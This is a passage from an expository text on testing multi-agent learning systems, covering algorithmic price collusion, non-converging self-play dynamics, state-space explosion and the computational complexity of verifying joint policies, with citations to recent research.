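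In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) report the most thorough test so far. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, froze them and reproduced the earlier result. When they forced one program to cut its price, the other lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs. They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which should benefit a colluding partner, but the partner lowered its price in 960 pairs.

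This alone does not rule out punishment, because a punishment rule may react to any departure from the agreed price. But in each of 914 pairs, all 225 states eventually lead back to the same price or cycle of prices. Prices in these pairs would recover from any disturbance, so the recovery is not evidence that the programs detected cheating.

Calvano and colleagues had already seen this pattern in 92 per cent of their sessions, and took it to mean that the programs restart cooperation. They argued that the return was not purely mechanical, because after a small forced cut both programs first cut their prices further, which a system that was simply settling back would not be expected to do. However, a table of 225 states can make prices fall before they rise, whether or not the fall serves as a punishment.

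A more direct test is to check whether a smarter form of cheating would pay. If one program is frozen, a tester can calculate the best possible plan against it exactly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that such a plan would raise a program's profits by 17.5 per cent on average, and that at least one program could have gained in 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs. A single price cut does not pay, but a planned series of prices often does, and the programs never learned to use one.

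This conflicts with the original study, in which both programs played best replies in about half of the sessions and lost only 0.2 per cent on average by failing to do so. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only one-step improvements. They also trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, and the best plan still gained 10.4 per cent. Five pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests unfinished learning explains at least part of the high prices.

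Customers pay too much on either view, and testing one program at a time would not have revealed the high prices. Against a rival that always charged the competitive price, the trained programs set prices only 12 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. The figure was 22 per cent against a rival that always charged the monopoly price, and 67 per cent against the partner from training. If the specification is "prices stay near the competitive level", each program passes when tested against a fixed competitive rival but the pair fails, so the high prices are emergent.

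Something similar may happen in real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations that compete in local pairs. Margins rose after both stations in a pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The margins do not show how the software kept prices up. It may not have learned to punish price cuts. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) notes that two sellers also tend to charge too much if each estimates demand as if it had no competitor.

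### Why a flat return does not show convergence

The pricing programs settled, but other learners keep changing their policies indefinitely. The simplest example is rock, paper, scissors. The learners' average return may not show that their policies are still changing.

Suppose a policy plays against a copy of itself and chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. A win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so it earns s − p on average. In the same way, paper earns r − s and scissors earns p − r. The policy's average return is

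r(s − p) + p(r − s) + s(p − r) = 0,

whatever the three probabilities are.

Under replicator dynamics, the probability of each action grows at a rate equal to that action's payoff minus the average payoff. Some simple reinforcement learning rules behave like this when their steps are very small. Because the average payoff here is zero, the growth rates are

(dr/dt)/r = s − p,  (dp/dt)/p = r − s,  (ds/dt)/s = p − r.

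These three rates add up to zero. Their sum is the growth rate of the product r × p × s, so the product stays constant. The product is largest at the balanced policy, which plays each action a third of the time. Its value there is 1/27, or about 0.0370. Any other policy starts with a smaller product, so it can never reach the balanced one. If it uses all three actions, it circles the balanced policy forever.

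Garrido-Merchán simulated this with starting probabilities of r = 0.40 for rock, p = 0.35 for paper and s = 0.25 for scissors, whose product is 0.0350. After 50,000 small steps, the product was 0.034995 and the probability of rock had returned to near its starting value, at 0.419. A plot of the average return would have been flat at zero throughout.

Meanwhile, the policy's weakness keeps changing. Against the starting policy, an opponent who always plays paper wins 0.15 points per round on average. A third of a cycle later, the policy plays rock 25 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and scissors 35 per cent. Always playing paper now loses 0.10 points per round, and always playing scissors wins 0.15. A tester who checked only for the first weakness would wrongly conclude that the policy could no longer be exploited.

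The amount that the best possible opponent could win measures the policy's exploitability. It is 0.15 at both moments and would be zero only at the balanced policy, so, unlike the return, it shows that the policy is unbalanced at both moments. The same caution applies to language models in self-play. Li and colleagues note that the return in such games, averaged over both sides, is always zero, so they define the training objective for each side separately.

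Larger steps make the problem worse. Garrido-Merchán also ran multiplicative weights, a common learning rule that shifts probability towards actions with higher past payoffs, for two players with a step size of 0.1. After 2,000 steps, the players were much further from the balanced policy, and the first player's probability of rock had dropped from 0.40 to 0.138. The average of their policies over the whole run, however, does approach balance. In such games, the latest checkpoint can therefore be much easier to beat than an average of all the earlier ones.

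### Chaos in a children's game

A cycle is predictable, but *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) showed that a small change to the rules can make learning unpredictable. In the study, two players each learn their own policy under replicator dynamics, and the payoff for a tie is changed so that one player gains a small amount ε and the other loses it.

The policies follow regular paths when ε is zero, but at other values some starting points lead to chaos, in which a tiny difference between two starting points grows exponentially. Three of the five starting points measured led to chaos when ε was 0.25, and four did when it was 0.5. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that nobody can say in advance which kind a given starting point will produce. Yet the average payoff on every path equals the payoff at the balanced policy, so a flat long-run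 average does not show whether a pair of policies has settled or is chaotic.

Learning is less likely to reach a stable result when there are more players, at least in games with random payoffs. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) analysed such games with many possible actions and found that the range of learning settings that lead to a stable result shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. Real tasks have more structure than random payoffs, so learning may stabilise more often in them.

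Shared interests do not guarantee stability, though. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) studied a large population that repeatedly chooses between two options that get worse as more people use them, such as two roads that get slower with traffic. They proved that if the two roads have different travel times for the same amount of traffic, and people adapt quickly enough, the population's behaviour becomes chaotic. The average travel time on each road still approaches its equilibrium value, but people spend more time travelling overall.

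A calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose the travel time on each of two identical roads equals the share of drivers using it. If drivers split evenly, everyone's travel time is 0.5. If the split instead alternates daily between 70–30 and 30–70, each road still averages 0.5 over time. But every day 70 per cent of drivers take 0.7 and 30 per cent take 0.3, so the average across drivers is 0.58. A record of each road's average travel time would not reveal this increase.

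### What can a test at one checkpoint establish?

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agents' policies at one moment in training. Its test results stay valid while learning is switched off, but they can soon go out of date if the agents keep learning.

The pricing experiments show how quickly this can happen. When Calvano and colleagues put programs from different pairs together, Δ fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, and a tester who measured it then would have reported a fairly competitive market. The programs kept learning, though, and Δ rose again to somewhat below its old level. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the time the original training had taken.

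Watching the policies is a safer way to judge whether training has finished than watching the return. The pricing sessions ended under a rule of this kind, which would not count the rotation in rock, paper, scissors as convergence. But policies can also stop changing because the agents have almost stopped exploring. The pricing programs usually settled only when they had nearly stopped making random choices, and many could still have done better by changing their policy while the others kept theirs.

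Testers can also save several checkpoints and play them against one another. If later checkpoints consistently beat earlier ones, the latest is probably the strongest. Garrido-Merchán warns that average win rates mean little if the checkpoints beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. This comparison can only cover strategies that some checkpoint has already learned. In hide-and-seek, no checkpoint from the first 300 million episodes would have included a seeker that could surf a box to the shelter.

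## How fast does the number of joint situations and joint policies grow?

The crossroads has only 2⁴ = 16 joint states, including the empty junction, and four cars that can each go or wait have 2⁴ = 16 joint actions. Exhaustive testing soon becomes impossible with larger groups, but how soon depends on what the tester wants to cover. A group usually has far more possible episodes than joint states, and the number of possible joint policies grows faster still.

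### Joint actions and joint states

If each of n agents has |A| actions, the group has |A|ⁿ joint actions. If each agent can be in m situations, the group has mⁿ joint states, not counting anything else in the environment that can change.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) studies teams of three, five and seven drones that search for three stationary targets on a 20 × 20 grid. At each step, a drone can stay still or move up, down, left or right. It can be in any of 400 cells, have any of 9 velocities and send any of 128 messages, so a single drone can be in 400 × 9 × 128 = 460,800 situations. The table shows how the counts grow with team size and how long a computer would take to check them all at a billion per second.

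| Drones | Joint actions | Joint positions | Time | Joint states with velocities and messages | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 6.4 × 10⁷ | 0.06 seconds | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ | 3 years |
| 5 | 3,125 | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 3 hours | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 660 billion years |
| 7 | 78,125 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 52 years | 4.4 × 10³⁹ | 10²³ years |

Faster computers offset only a little of this growth, because adding two drones multiplies the number of joint positions by 160,000. A computer a thousand times faster would get through the joint positions of seven drones in 19 days but would need more than 8,000 years for nine.

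The number of joint actions matters little to someone testing a frozen, deterministic policy, because the policy produces only one joint action in each situation. It matters more if the policy is stochastic, or if the tester wants to know what happens when a drone does something unexpected.

The number of joint states is an upper limit on the situations a tester might have to check, and sometimes far fewer need checking. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) describes an extreme case in which no agent's movements or observations depend on the others, and the group's reward is the sum of separate rewards. The joint problem then splits into one problem per agent. For five such drones, a tester would have 5 × 460,800 = 2.3 million cases to check instead of 2.1 × 10²⁸. If the specification splits up in the same way, nothing in such a group could be emergent.

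This shortcut doesn't work for collisions, because they depend on the positions of two drones. Checking each of the ten pairs of drones in all 160,000 of its joint positions would take only 1.6 million cases, but it could miss failures, because the drones react to messages from their neighbours and a pair may behave differently when a third drone is near. At the crossroads, every pair and trio of cars passed, and the only failure required all four.

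### Episodes

A group can choose from |A|ⁿ joint actions at each step. If nothing in the environment is random, one starting state allows (|A|ⁿ)ᵀ different episodes of T steps. Farooq and Iqbal's episodes last up to 200 steps, so for five drones the number is 3,125²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁹⁹.

Trained drones would produce hardly any of these. If neither the policies nor the environment is random, each starting state leads to exactly one episode. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) therefore defines a test case as a starting state, which the tester executes by running the group for one episode. With fixed targets and starting velocities, five drones would have about 10¹³ test cases. Running them all for 200 steps each, at a billion steps a second, would take 24 days. Seven drones would take about 10,000 years.

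With randomness, a starting state no longer determines a single episode. If chance decides between two outcomes at each of 200 steps, one starting state can lead to as many as 2²⁰⁰ episodes, or about 10⁶⁰. A tester who runs every starting state once therefore sees very few of the possible episodes.

A tester can often work with joint states instead of episodes. Two episodes that reach the same joint state have the same possible futures, so the tester needs to work out only once where that state can lead. A search over 10¹³ joint positions can therefore sometimes replace one over 10⁶⁹⁹ episodes.

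It only works if the joint state contains everything that affects the future and the oracle's verdict. If the oracle includes a deadline, the state has to include the number of steps so far, which multiplies the number of joint states by about 200. If the policies have memory, the state has to include the contents of each agent's memory. Ten bits of memory per drone would multiply the number of joint states of a five-drone team by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

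### Joint policies

A car at the crossroads makes one of two observations and takes one of two actions. If its policy uses no memory or randomness, it can follow 2² = 4 policies, and four cars have 4⁴ = 256 joint policies. Testing every joint policy from each of the fifteen starting states would take 3,840 runs.

All 256 would fail. A car has to go when the arm to its right is empty, or it would never leave when it is alone. When all four cars are present, at least one has to go even though the arm to its right is occupied, or they would wait forever. Suppose only that car and the one on its right are at the junction. The first car goes, and so does the second, because the arm to its own right is empty, and they collide. The cars would therefore need memory, random choices or more information to avoid failure, not just a better rule, and testing a single joint policy could not have shown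 this.

Researchers run exhaustive checks of this kind on small models. *Reachability-Certified Subteam Decomposition for Locally Interacting Multi-Agent MDPs* (2026) tests two agents on a line of two to five cells, with every starting state and every feasible sequence of actions for up to six steps. The test covered 23,268 reachable states and 124,380 transitions between them. A separate check evaluated all 256 joint policies of a small model under each of eight reward tables.

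Memory makes the number of policies grow much faster. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, derive the count for a Dec-POMDP in which agents take their first action before they have observed anything. At the first step, an agent has only one possible history, the empty one. At the second step it has made one of |O| possible observations, at the third it has made one of |O|² possible pairs, and so on. Over T steps, the number of histories is

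1 + |O| + |O|² + … + |O|ᵀ⁻¹ = (|O|ᵀ − 1)/(|O| − 1).

A deterministic policy, meaning one without randomness, assigns one of |A| actions to each history. An agent therefore has

|A|^((|O|ᵀ − 1)/(|O| − 1))

policies, and for n agents this number is raised to the power n.

The histories do not need to include the agent's own actions, because an agent with a deterministic policy can work out what it did from what it saw. Including them would count policies separately even when they differ only in situations that never arise. With three actions and two observations over three steps, the count would be 3⁴³, or about 3 × 10²⁰, although only 3⁷ = 2,187 policies behave differently.

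These are the numbers for a standard test problem in which two agents stand in a hallway with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. Each agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen, and it hears the tiger on the left or the right, sometimes on the wrong side.

| Steps | Histories per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
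| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | about 6 × 10¹⁴ | about 4 × 10²⁹ |

Going through every joint policy at a billion a second would take a little over two days for four steps and 12 trillion years for five. A policy with one more step has a first action and, for each possible first observation, a complete policy for the remaining steps. With two observations, each extra step squares the number of policies per agent and multiplies the result by three.

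This problem has only two states, since the tiger is behind one door or the other. Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2014), in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs*, note that the number of states matters surprisingly little here, because it affects only the computation needed to evaluate each policy. The number of different histories the agents can have matters much more. Amato contrasts this with a fully observed problem, where a policy can assign a joint action to each state. If both agents could see the tiger, each of the 2 states could be assigned any of 9 joint actions, giving only 9² = 81 such policies, however long the episode.

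If a drone could make only two different observations at each step, it would have 2²⁰⁰ − 1 histories over 200 steps, and the formula would give a number of policies with about 10⁶⁰ digits. A neural network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each can represent only a tiny fraction of these policies, because it has at most 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ settings, a number with about 96,000 digits. That is still far too many to test one by one.

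Someone testing one frozen group does not have to consider every possible joint policy. The number of joint policies matters for broader claims, for example that no joint policy of a certain kind can fail, that an agent works with every possible partner, or that a group will stay safe whatever it learns next.

The formula also leaves out random policies, of which there are infinitely many. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis prove that at least one deterministic joint policy is always among the best, so a designer who wants the best team can ignore the random ones. But a tester has to test whatever policies the training produced, which may well be random.

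Evaluating one joint policy takes much less computation than evaluating all of them, but it can still take a lot. According to *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026), the computation needed to calculate a joint policy's exact average return grows with |S| × |O|ⁿᵀ. For the tiger problem over ten steps, this is 2 × 2²⁰, or about 2 million, which is easy to compute, while the number of joint policies is about 10⁹⁷⁶. For five drones with two observations each and 200 steps, |O|ⁿᵀ alone is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. If many agents are interchangeable, merging equivalent cases can greatly reduce the computation.

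### Positions that vary continuously

Real drones do not move from cell to cell. To count their joint states, a tester can divide the space into cells of width ε and treat all the points in a cell as one case. If each of n agents has k coordinates, and each coordinate has a range of length L, the number of cells is

(L/ε)ⁿᵏ.

Suppose the five drones fly over a square with sides of 20 metres, and only their positions on the map matter. Dividing the square into cells one metre wide gives the same 400 cells as before, and about 10¹³ joint positions. Cells ten centimetres wide give each drone 40,000 possible positions and the group about 10²³ joint positions, which would take 3 million years to go through at a billion a second. If we also include each drone's height and its velocity in three directions, the group has 30 coordinates, and halving the cell width in every coordinate multiplies the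 number of joint situations by 2³⁰, or about a billion.

Farooq and Iqbal expect that a continuous version of their task could have 10 to 100 times as many states, depending on the resolution. They check drones in pairs, and a pair's positions take four coordinates, so a hundred times as many cells would make each cell only about three times narrower along each coordinate.

Testing every cell also doesn't test every situation. A test from the middle of a cell shows what happens at that point, but the outcome may differ elsewhere in the cell. A policy that chooses between left and right has to switch somewhere, and if the boundary passes through a cell, two starting points in that cell can lead to different actions.

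Small differences can also grow. Suppose the distance between two nearby joint states increases by 10 per cent at each step. After 200 steps it is 190 million times as large, so to know the final positions to within ten centimetres, a tester would have to start with cells half a nanometre wide. If the group instead tends to return to the same paths after a disturbance, the differences shrink and much wider cells are enough. Before choosing ε, the tester therefore needs some information about how the group moves, which the number of cells alone does not provide.

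### Most joint states may never occur

Without randomness, five drones starting from one known position pass through at most 201 joint states in 200 steps, a tiny fraction of 2.1 × 10²⁸. The huge counts may therefore be irrelevant to anyone who has a fixed joint policy.

The joint states that matter in that case form the reachable set, which contains every possible starting state and every state that the joint policy can lead to from there with nonzero probability. A simple search can find this set. For each starting state, the search looks up the policy's joint action and lists every state that could come next. It then does the same for each listed state it has not yet visited, and stops when no new states appear.

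The saving can be large. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied such a search to a policy that plans the maintenance of three road bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 0 to 9, and the model also tracks the budget, the year, the position in a four-year budget cycle, and whether the simulation has set the initial conditions. Multiplying the numbers of possible values gives 1,848,000 combinations, but many are impossible because the year determines the position in the budget cycle. The full model has only 156,579 states, and the search for bridge failures under the trained policy covered 27,856.

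One network controls all three bridges and sees everything, so this is not a decentralised team, but the same search works for several memoryless policies. In *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025), Gross had already combined trained turn-taking agents with this type of exhaustive checking and found that it scaled better than checking the whole game.

The search also finds rare events, such as the maintenance policy using up its budget, which has a probability of about one in 850,000. A tester who ran 10,000 random episodes would almost certainly have missed this.

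Farooq and Iqbal report an even larger reduction for a pair of drones. Their model includes additional variables, which bring the number of combinations to about 94 million per drone and 8.8 × 10¹⁵ per pair. Only about 160,000 of the pair's combinations are reachable.

However, 160,000 is also roughly the number of ways to place two drones on 400 cells. The drones can start anywhere on the grid, and the reachable set includes every starting state, so it must contain about 10¹³ joint states for five drones and about 10¹⁸ for seven, however predictable the policies are. Farooq and Iqbal avoid building the full model for five or seven drones by checking each pair separately and replacing the other drones with a statistical model of their behaviour.

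Randomness also enlarges the reachable set. Suppose five drones start from one known position and follow fixed routes, but a gust of wind can hold any of them back at any step. After ten steps, each drone has made between 0 and 10 moves, so the group can be in 11⁵ = 161,051 joint positions, compared with one if there were no wind. The reachable set is therefore likely to be small if there are few starting states and little randomness, or if the rules of the environment exclude most combinations.

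A tester often cannot tell in advance whether this is the case. The policy is a neural network, and in general the only way to learn where it leads is to query it state by state. The search has to visit every reachable state, so it is practical only if there are few of them. Gross's search and the calculation that followed took 51 seconds for 27,856 states, or about 545 states a second. At that speed, 10¹³ joint positions would take about 600 years, so the assumption of a billion checks a second is generous. The computer also has to store which states it has visited. Even at one bit per joint position, this takes 1.3 terabytes for five drones and about 200 petabytes for seven.

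A search that runs out of time may still have found a real collision, but it cannot show that there are none.

Policies with memory make the problem harder because the search has to cover combinations of joint states and memories. A recurrent network, a common type of network with memory, stores what it remembers as a list of continuous numbers. Many possible lists don't correspond to anything the agent could have experienced, so a tester who includes them all may find failures that cannot happen. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists as an open question how to describe the histories that can occur without either enumerating them or including far too many impossible ones.

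## Could a cleverer algorithm avoid the enumeration?

A problem can have a huge number of cases and still be easy to solve. A road map with a few hundred junctions has more possible routes than anyone could list, but a satnav finds the shortest one in a moment because it can discard most routes without checking them. Complexity theory studies which problems allow shortcuts like this. It sorts problems into classes by how much time or memory an algorithm needs in the worst case as the input gets longer. Four of these classes matter here, and each contains the ones listed above it.

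| Class | Problems it contains |
|---|---|
| P | An algorithm can solve them in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps for an input of length n |
| NP | Whenever the answer is yes, there is a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time |
| PSPACE | An algorithm can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| NEXP | Whenever the answer is yes, there is a proof, perhaps exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time |

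A problem is hard for a class if an algorithm can quickly translate every problem in the class into it. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class.

Designing and testing a group of agents involves three different problems. A designer wants to find a good joint policy. A tester already has the policies and wants to know either whether the group can ever reach a bad state or whether one policy can choose a bad action at a single step.

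### Finding a good joint policy

The best-known hardness result is about designing a joint policy. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first appeared in 2000) proves that it is NEXP-complete to decide whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with an expected total reward of at least K. This holds for any fixed number of two or more agents, provided the episode has fewer steps than the model has states. With one agent, the problem is only PSPACE-complete, or P-complete if the agent sees the whole state.

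The proof starts from a tiling puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete. The player must cover an n × n grid with square tiles of a few types. The rules list which types may sit side by side and which may sit one above the other, and they fix the type in the top-left corner. A short description can define a huge puzzle, because writing n = 1,024 takes only eleven binary digits but gives a grid with over a million squares.

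Bernstein and colleagues turn the puzzle into a game for two agents:

1. The environment picks two squares at random, one binary digit per step, which takes 40 steps for this grid. Agent 1 sees only the digits of the first square, and agent 2 only those of the second.
2. Each agent names a tile type for its own square.
3. The environment checks the two answers. If the squares are the same, the tiles must match. If the first square is the top-left corner, its tile must be the required one. If the second square is directly to the right of the first or directly below it, the rules must allow the two tiles together. The agents get 0 if they pass and −1 if they fail.

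Neither agent knows which square the other has, so each policy has to assign a tile to every square in advance, which makes it a complete tiling. The expected reward is 0 only if both agents use the same tiling and it obeys all the rules. An algorithm that could quickly decide whether such a joint policy exists would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

The game's state stores only a few facts about how the two squares relate, such as whether their digits have matched so far, rather than the squares themselves. The number of states therefore grows polynomially with the number of digits in n, while the number of squares grows exponentially.

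The difficulty comes from the agents' separate information. A single controller that saw both squares could pick two tiles that suited them without needing a complete tiling. Garrido-Merchán adds that no algorithm can quickly rewrite every Dec-POMDP as a single-agent problem of manageable size unless PSPACE and NEXP are the same class. Goldman and Zilberstein cite a proof that, in the worst case, finding a nearly optimal joint policy is just as hard as finding the best one.

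### What the planning result means for testers

Testing a given joint policy does not require solving this problem. Suppose a tester has the policies of two agents in the tiling game as completed tables for the 1,024 × 1,024 grid. A computer can check the tables against each other, and check all neighbouring squares, in a fraction of a second, using about 3.1 million comparisons. A designer would have 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible tables to choose from for each agent, even with only two tile types.

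The result does apply to some broader claims, such as the claim that no joint policy can pass. At the crossroads, for example, all 256 memoryless joint policies fail. The planning problem is to decide whether some joint policy can pass, so deciding in general whether all of them fail is the same problem with yes and no swapped.

It can also apply when the partners are unknown. Suppose a tester wants to know how far one unknown partner could lower the average score of a known, fixed policy. The fixed policy acts as part of the environment, so finding the worst partner is a single-agent planning problem, which is in PSPACE. With two unknown partners that see different things, finding the worst pair is a Dec-POMDP again.

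### Can a given group reach a bad state?

Now suppose the policies are fixed and each of n agents has a limited number of possible states, where a state includes the contents of the agent's memory. Deciding whether the group can ever reach a bad joint state is then PSPACE-complete.

The problem is in PSPACE because a tester can solve it with very little memory. If nothing is random, the tester runs the group and stores only the current joint state and the number of steps taken. Once the steps outnumber the joint states, the group must have repeated a joint state, so a bad state that has not appeared yet never will. For the five drones in the previous section, the joint state and the step counter need 95 bits each, or less than 24 bytes together, but the run could take 2.1 × 10²⁸ steps.

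If chance plays a part, the tester can use the method behind Savitch's theorem. To check whether the group can get from state A to state B in a given number of steps, the tester tries every joint state as a halfway point and tests each half the same way. For the five drones, this needs a few kilobytes of memory but far more time.

The problem is PSPACE-hard because a line of simple agents can simulate a computer. Each agent represents one memory cell, and its state consists of the symbol in that cell and, if the computer is working on the cell, the current point in the program. At each step, every agent updates its state by a fixed rule based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. A line of n agents can therefore run any program that needs n cells of memory. If the bad outcome is defined as the program answering yes, a fast way to predict whether the group reaches it would solve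 every problem in PSPACE quickly.

The agents in this construction are identical, follow a deterministic rule, see only their neighbours and start from one known state. Therefore, none of these simplifications is enough to make the problem easy in general.

The search through reachable states described in the previous section is consistent with this. Its running time is polynomial in the number of joint states and transitions, but a tester doesn't start with a list of joint states. If ten agents can each be in ten situations, the tester starts with descriptions of 100 situations, while the list would have 10 billion entries. An eleventh agent adds ten situations to the descriptions but makes the list ten times as long. Garrido-Merchán finds the same pattern in planning for teams that see the whole state, where the exponential growth is usually hidden in the size of the input.

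The problem is somewhat easier when episodes have a time limit. If an episode lasts at most 200 steps, a record of a failed episode is a short proof of the failure that anyone can check by replaying it, so the problem is in NP. There may be no comparably short proof that a group has no failures.

### Checking one decision of one neural policy

Even a single decision can be hard to check if a neural network makes it. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot with an obstacle straight ahead must not choose "forward" for any sensor reading within the noise range. Deciding whether a network can break such a rule is NP-hard.

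Many networks are built from units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Across inputs that turn on the same units, the network is linear and easy to check. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ on–off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

A small construction shows why no general shortcut is likely. In the logic puzzle 3-SAT, each condition says that at least one of three statements is true, for example "x or y or not z". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit

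max(0, z − x − y)

outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. A network can have one such unit for each condition and add up their outputs, so the total is 0 only if all the conditions hold. Suppose the policy goes when the total is 0 and otherwise waits. To find out whether it ever goes, a tester has to find out whether the puzzle has a solution. If the inputs can take values between 0 and 1, extra units can add a penalty for these, so the argument still works.

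A tester may also want to know how many inputs are unsafe. Marzari and colleagues report that finding all of them exactly is #P-hard. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem. In the example, if every input is 0 or 1, the number of inputs that make the policy go equals the number of solutions to the puzzle.

Checking each agent's decisions separately takes time that grows only in proportion to the number of agents. Marzari and colleagues make this possible for cooperative teams by defining a violation as at least one agent's own policy breaking the rule. But separate checks can miss emergent failures such as the blocked crossroads. According to the survey, it is an open question when they are enough to show that a team is safe.

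### What memory adds

If a tester knows what is in a recurrent policy's memory, the one-step check is the same as before. But to find out which memory contents can arise, the tester has to look at earlier steps and at the other agents, so checking one decision becomes a reachability problem.

Some methods turn the memory into a finite list of cases, and Marzari and colleagues note that this list can grow exponentially with the number of stored values. Even if a policy stores only 64 values and the tester distinguishes just "high" and "low" for each, there are 2⁶⁴ cases, or about 18 billion billion.

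No algorithm could solve the problem in general if the networks computed with unlimited precision and no time limit. A recurrent network could then imitate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Real computers round their numbers, so the number of cases is finite, though it may be enormous.

### Which results rule out a fast algorithm?

The planning result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm outright, because P and NEXP are provably different. The other results depend on unproven assumptions.

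| Problem | Complexity | What rules out a polynomial-time algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Find a good joint policy for two or more agents | NEXP-complete | P ≠ NEXP, which is proved |
| Decide whether a given group can ever reach a bad state | PSPACE-complete | P ≠ PSPACE, which would follow from P ≠ NP |
| Decide whether one neural policy can choose a bad action at one step | NP-hard | P ≠ NP, which is unproved |
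| Count the unsafe inputs of that policy exactly | #P-hard | P ≠ NP would be enough |

Bernstein and colleagues also expect planning to take doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially, but this is still an assumption.

Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, but the question was still open in December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the probability that P ≠ NP at 96 per cent. He had lowered his estimate from 97 to 95 per cent after a surprise in October, then raised it when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP in November.

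Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) unexpectedly refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. The paper gives an algorithm that also counts the solutions, and the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than the number of variables. NP-hardness never proved that a problem takes exponential time, and the refutation removes the usual argument for expecting it to.

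This changes nothing in practice for testers. OpenAI found a similar algorithm, and Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is still an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the solvers engineers already use.

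### Structure that makes the problems easier

Planning becomes easier when the agents affect one another less. Goldman and Zilberstein consider two robots that must meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each robot observes its own position but not the other's, and its moves sometimes fail. Neither robot's actions affect how the other moves or what it observes, and together their observations reveal the whole state.

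Under these conditions, a robot can choose its best action using only its current position and the time. On a 10 × 10 grid with 20 steps, its policy needs 2,000 entries, compared with about 10³⁸ for a table that covers every sequence of observations. Since the policies are short enough to write down and check, the planning problem is only NP-complete. If there is one possible meeting place and all moves carry the same penalty, each robot can take its own quickest route, and the problem is in P.

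The robots are no longer independent if both can push the same obstacle, or if one carries a torch that changes what the other sees. Without independence, the problem remains NEXP-complete even if the agents share a goal. Goldman and Zilberstein leave open how hard the problem is when the agents are independent but their combined observations do not reveal the state.

Independence helps testers even more. If five drones ignore one another, and their starting positions and any gusts of wind are also independent, a tester can list the situations each drone could be in at each step. Two drones can collide only if their lists allow the same cell at the same step. Over 200 steps, the lists have at most 461 million entries in total, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁸ joint states. But drones that ignore one another can't give way, so this shortcut doesn't work for the teams whose coordination most needs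 testing.

Choosing a joint action is also easier when each agent interacts with only a few others. Goldman and Zilberstein describe planning methods whose computation grows exponentially with the width of the interaction graph, which is roughly the number of agents the planner has to consider together, rather than with the size of the whole group. In a convoy where each vehicle reacts only to the one in front, this number stays small however long the convoy is. Long runs can still be hard to predict, because the agents in the line that imitates a computer also interact only with their neighbours.

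Learning can sometimes avoid the growth in joint actions. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends an action to each agent, and no agent can gain by ignoring its recommendation. A traffic light works like this. Garrido-Merchán reports that agents can learn some such equilibria from an amount of experience that grows with the size of the largest single action set, instead of the product of all the sets' sizes. For ten agents with five actions each, the experience needed would depend on the 5 actions in a single set instead of the 9,765,625 joint actions.

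The agents may have to remember the past, and they need the shared signal when they are deployed. If their policies can depend only on the current state, the problem is probably hard again, even for two players who take turns. The number of joint states still grows with the number of agents.

An equilibrium isn't necessarily a good outcome, either. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, animals meet in pairs and either fight over food or share it. The population settles when half the animals are fighters. Each animal then earns 0.5 on average, although each would earn 1 if they all shared.

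### Why a hard problem can have easy cases

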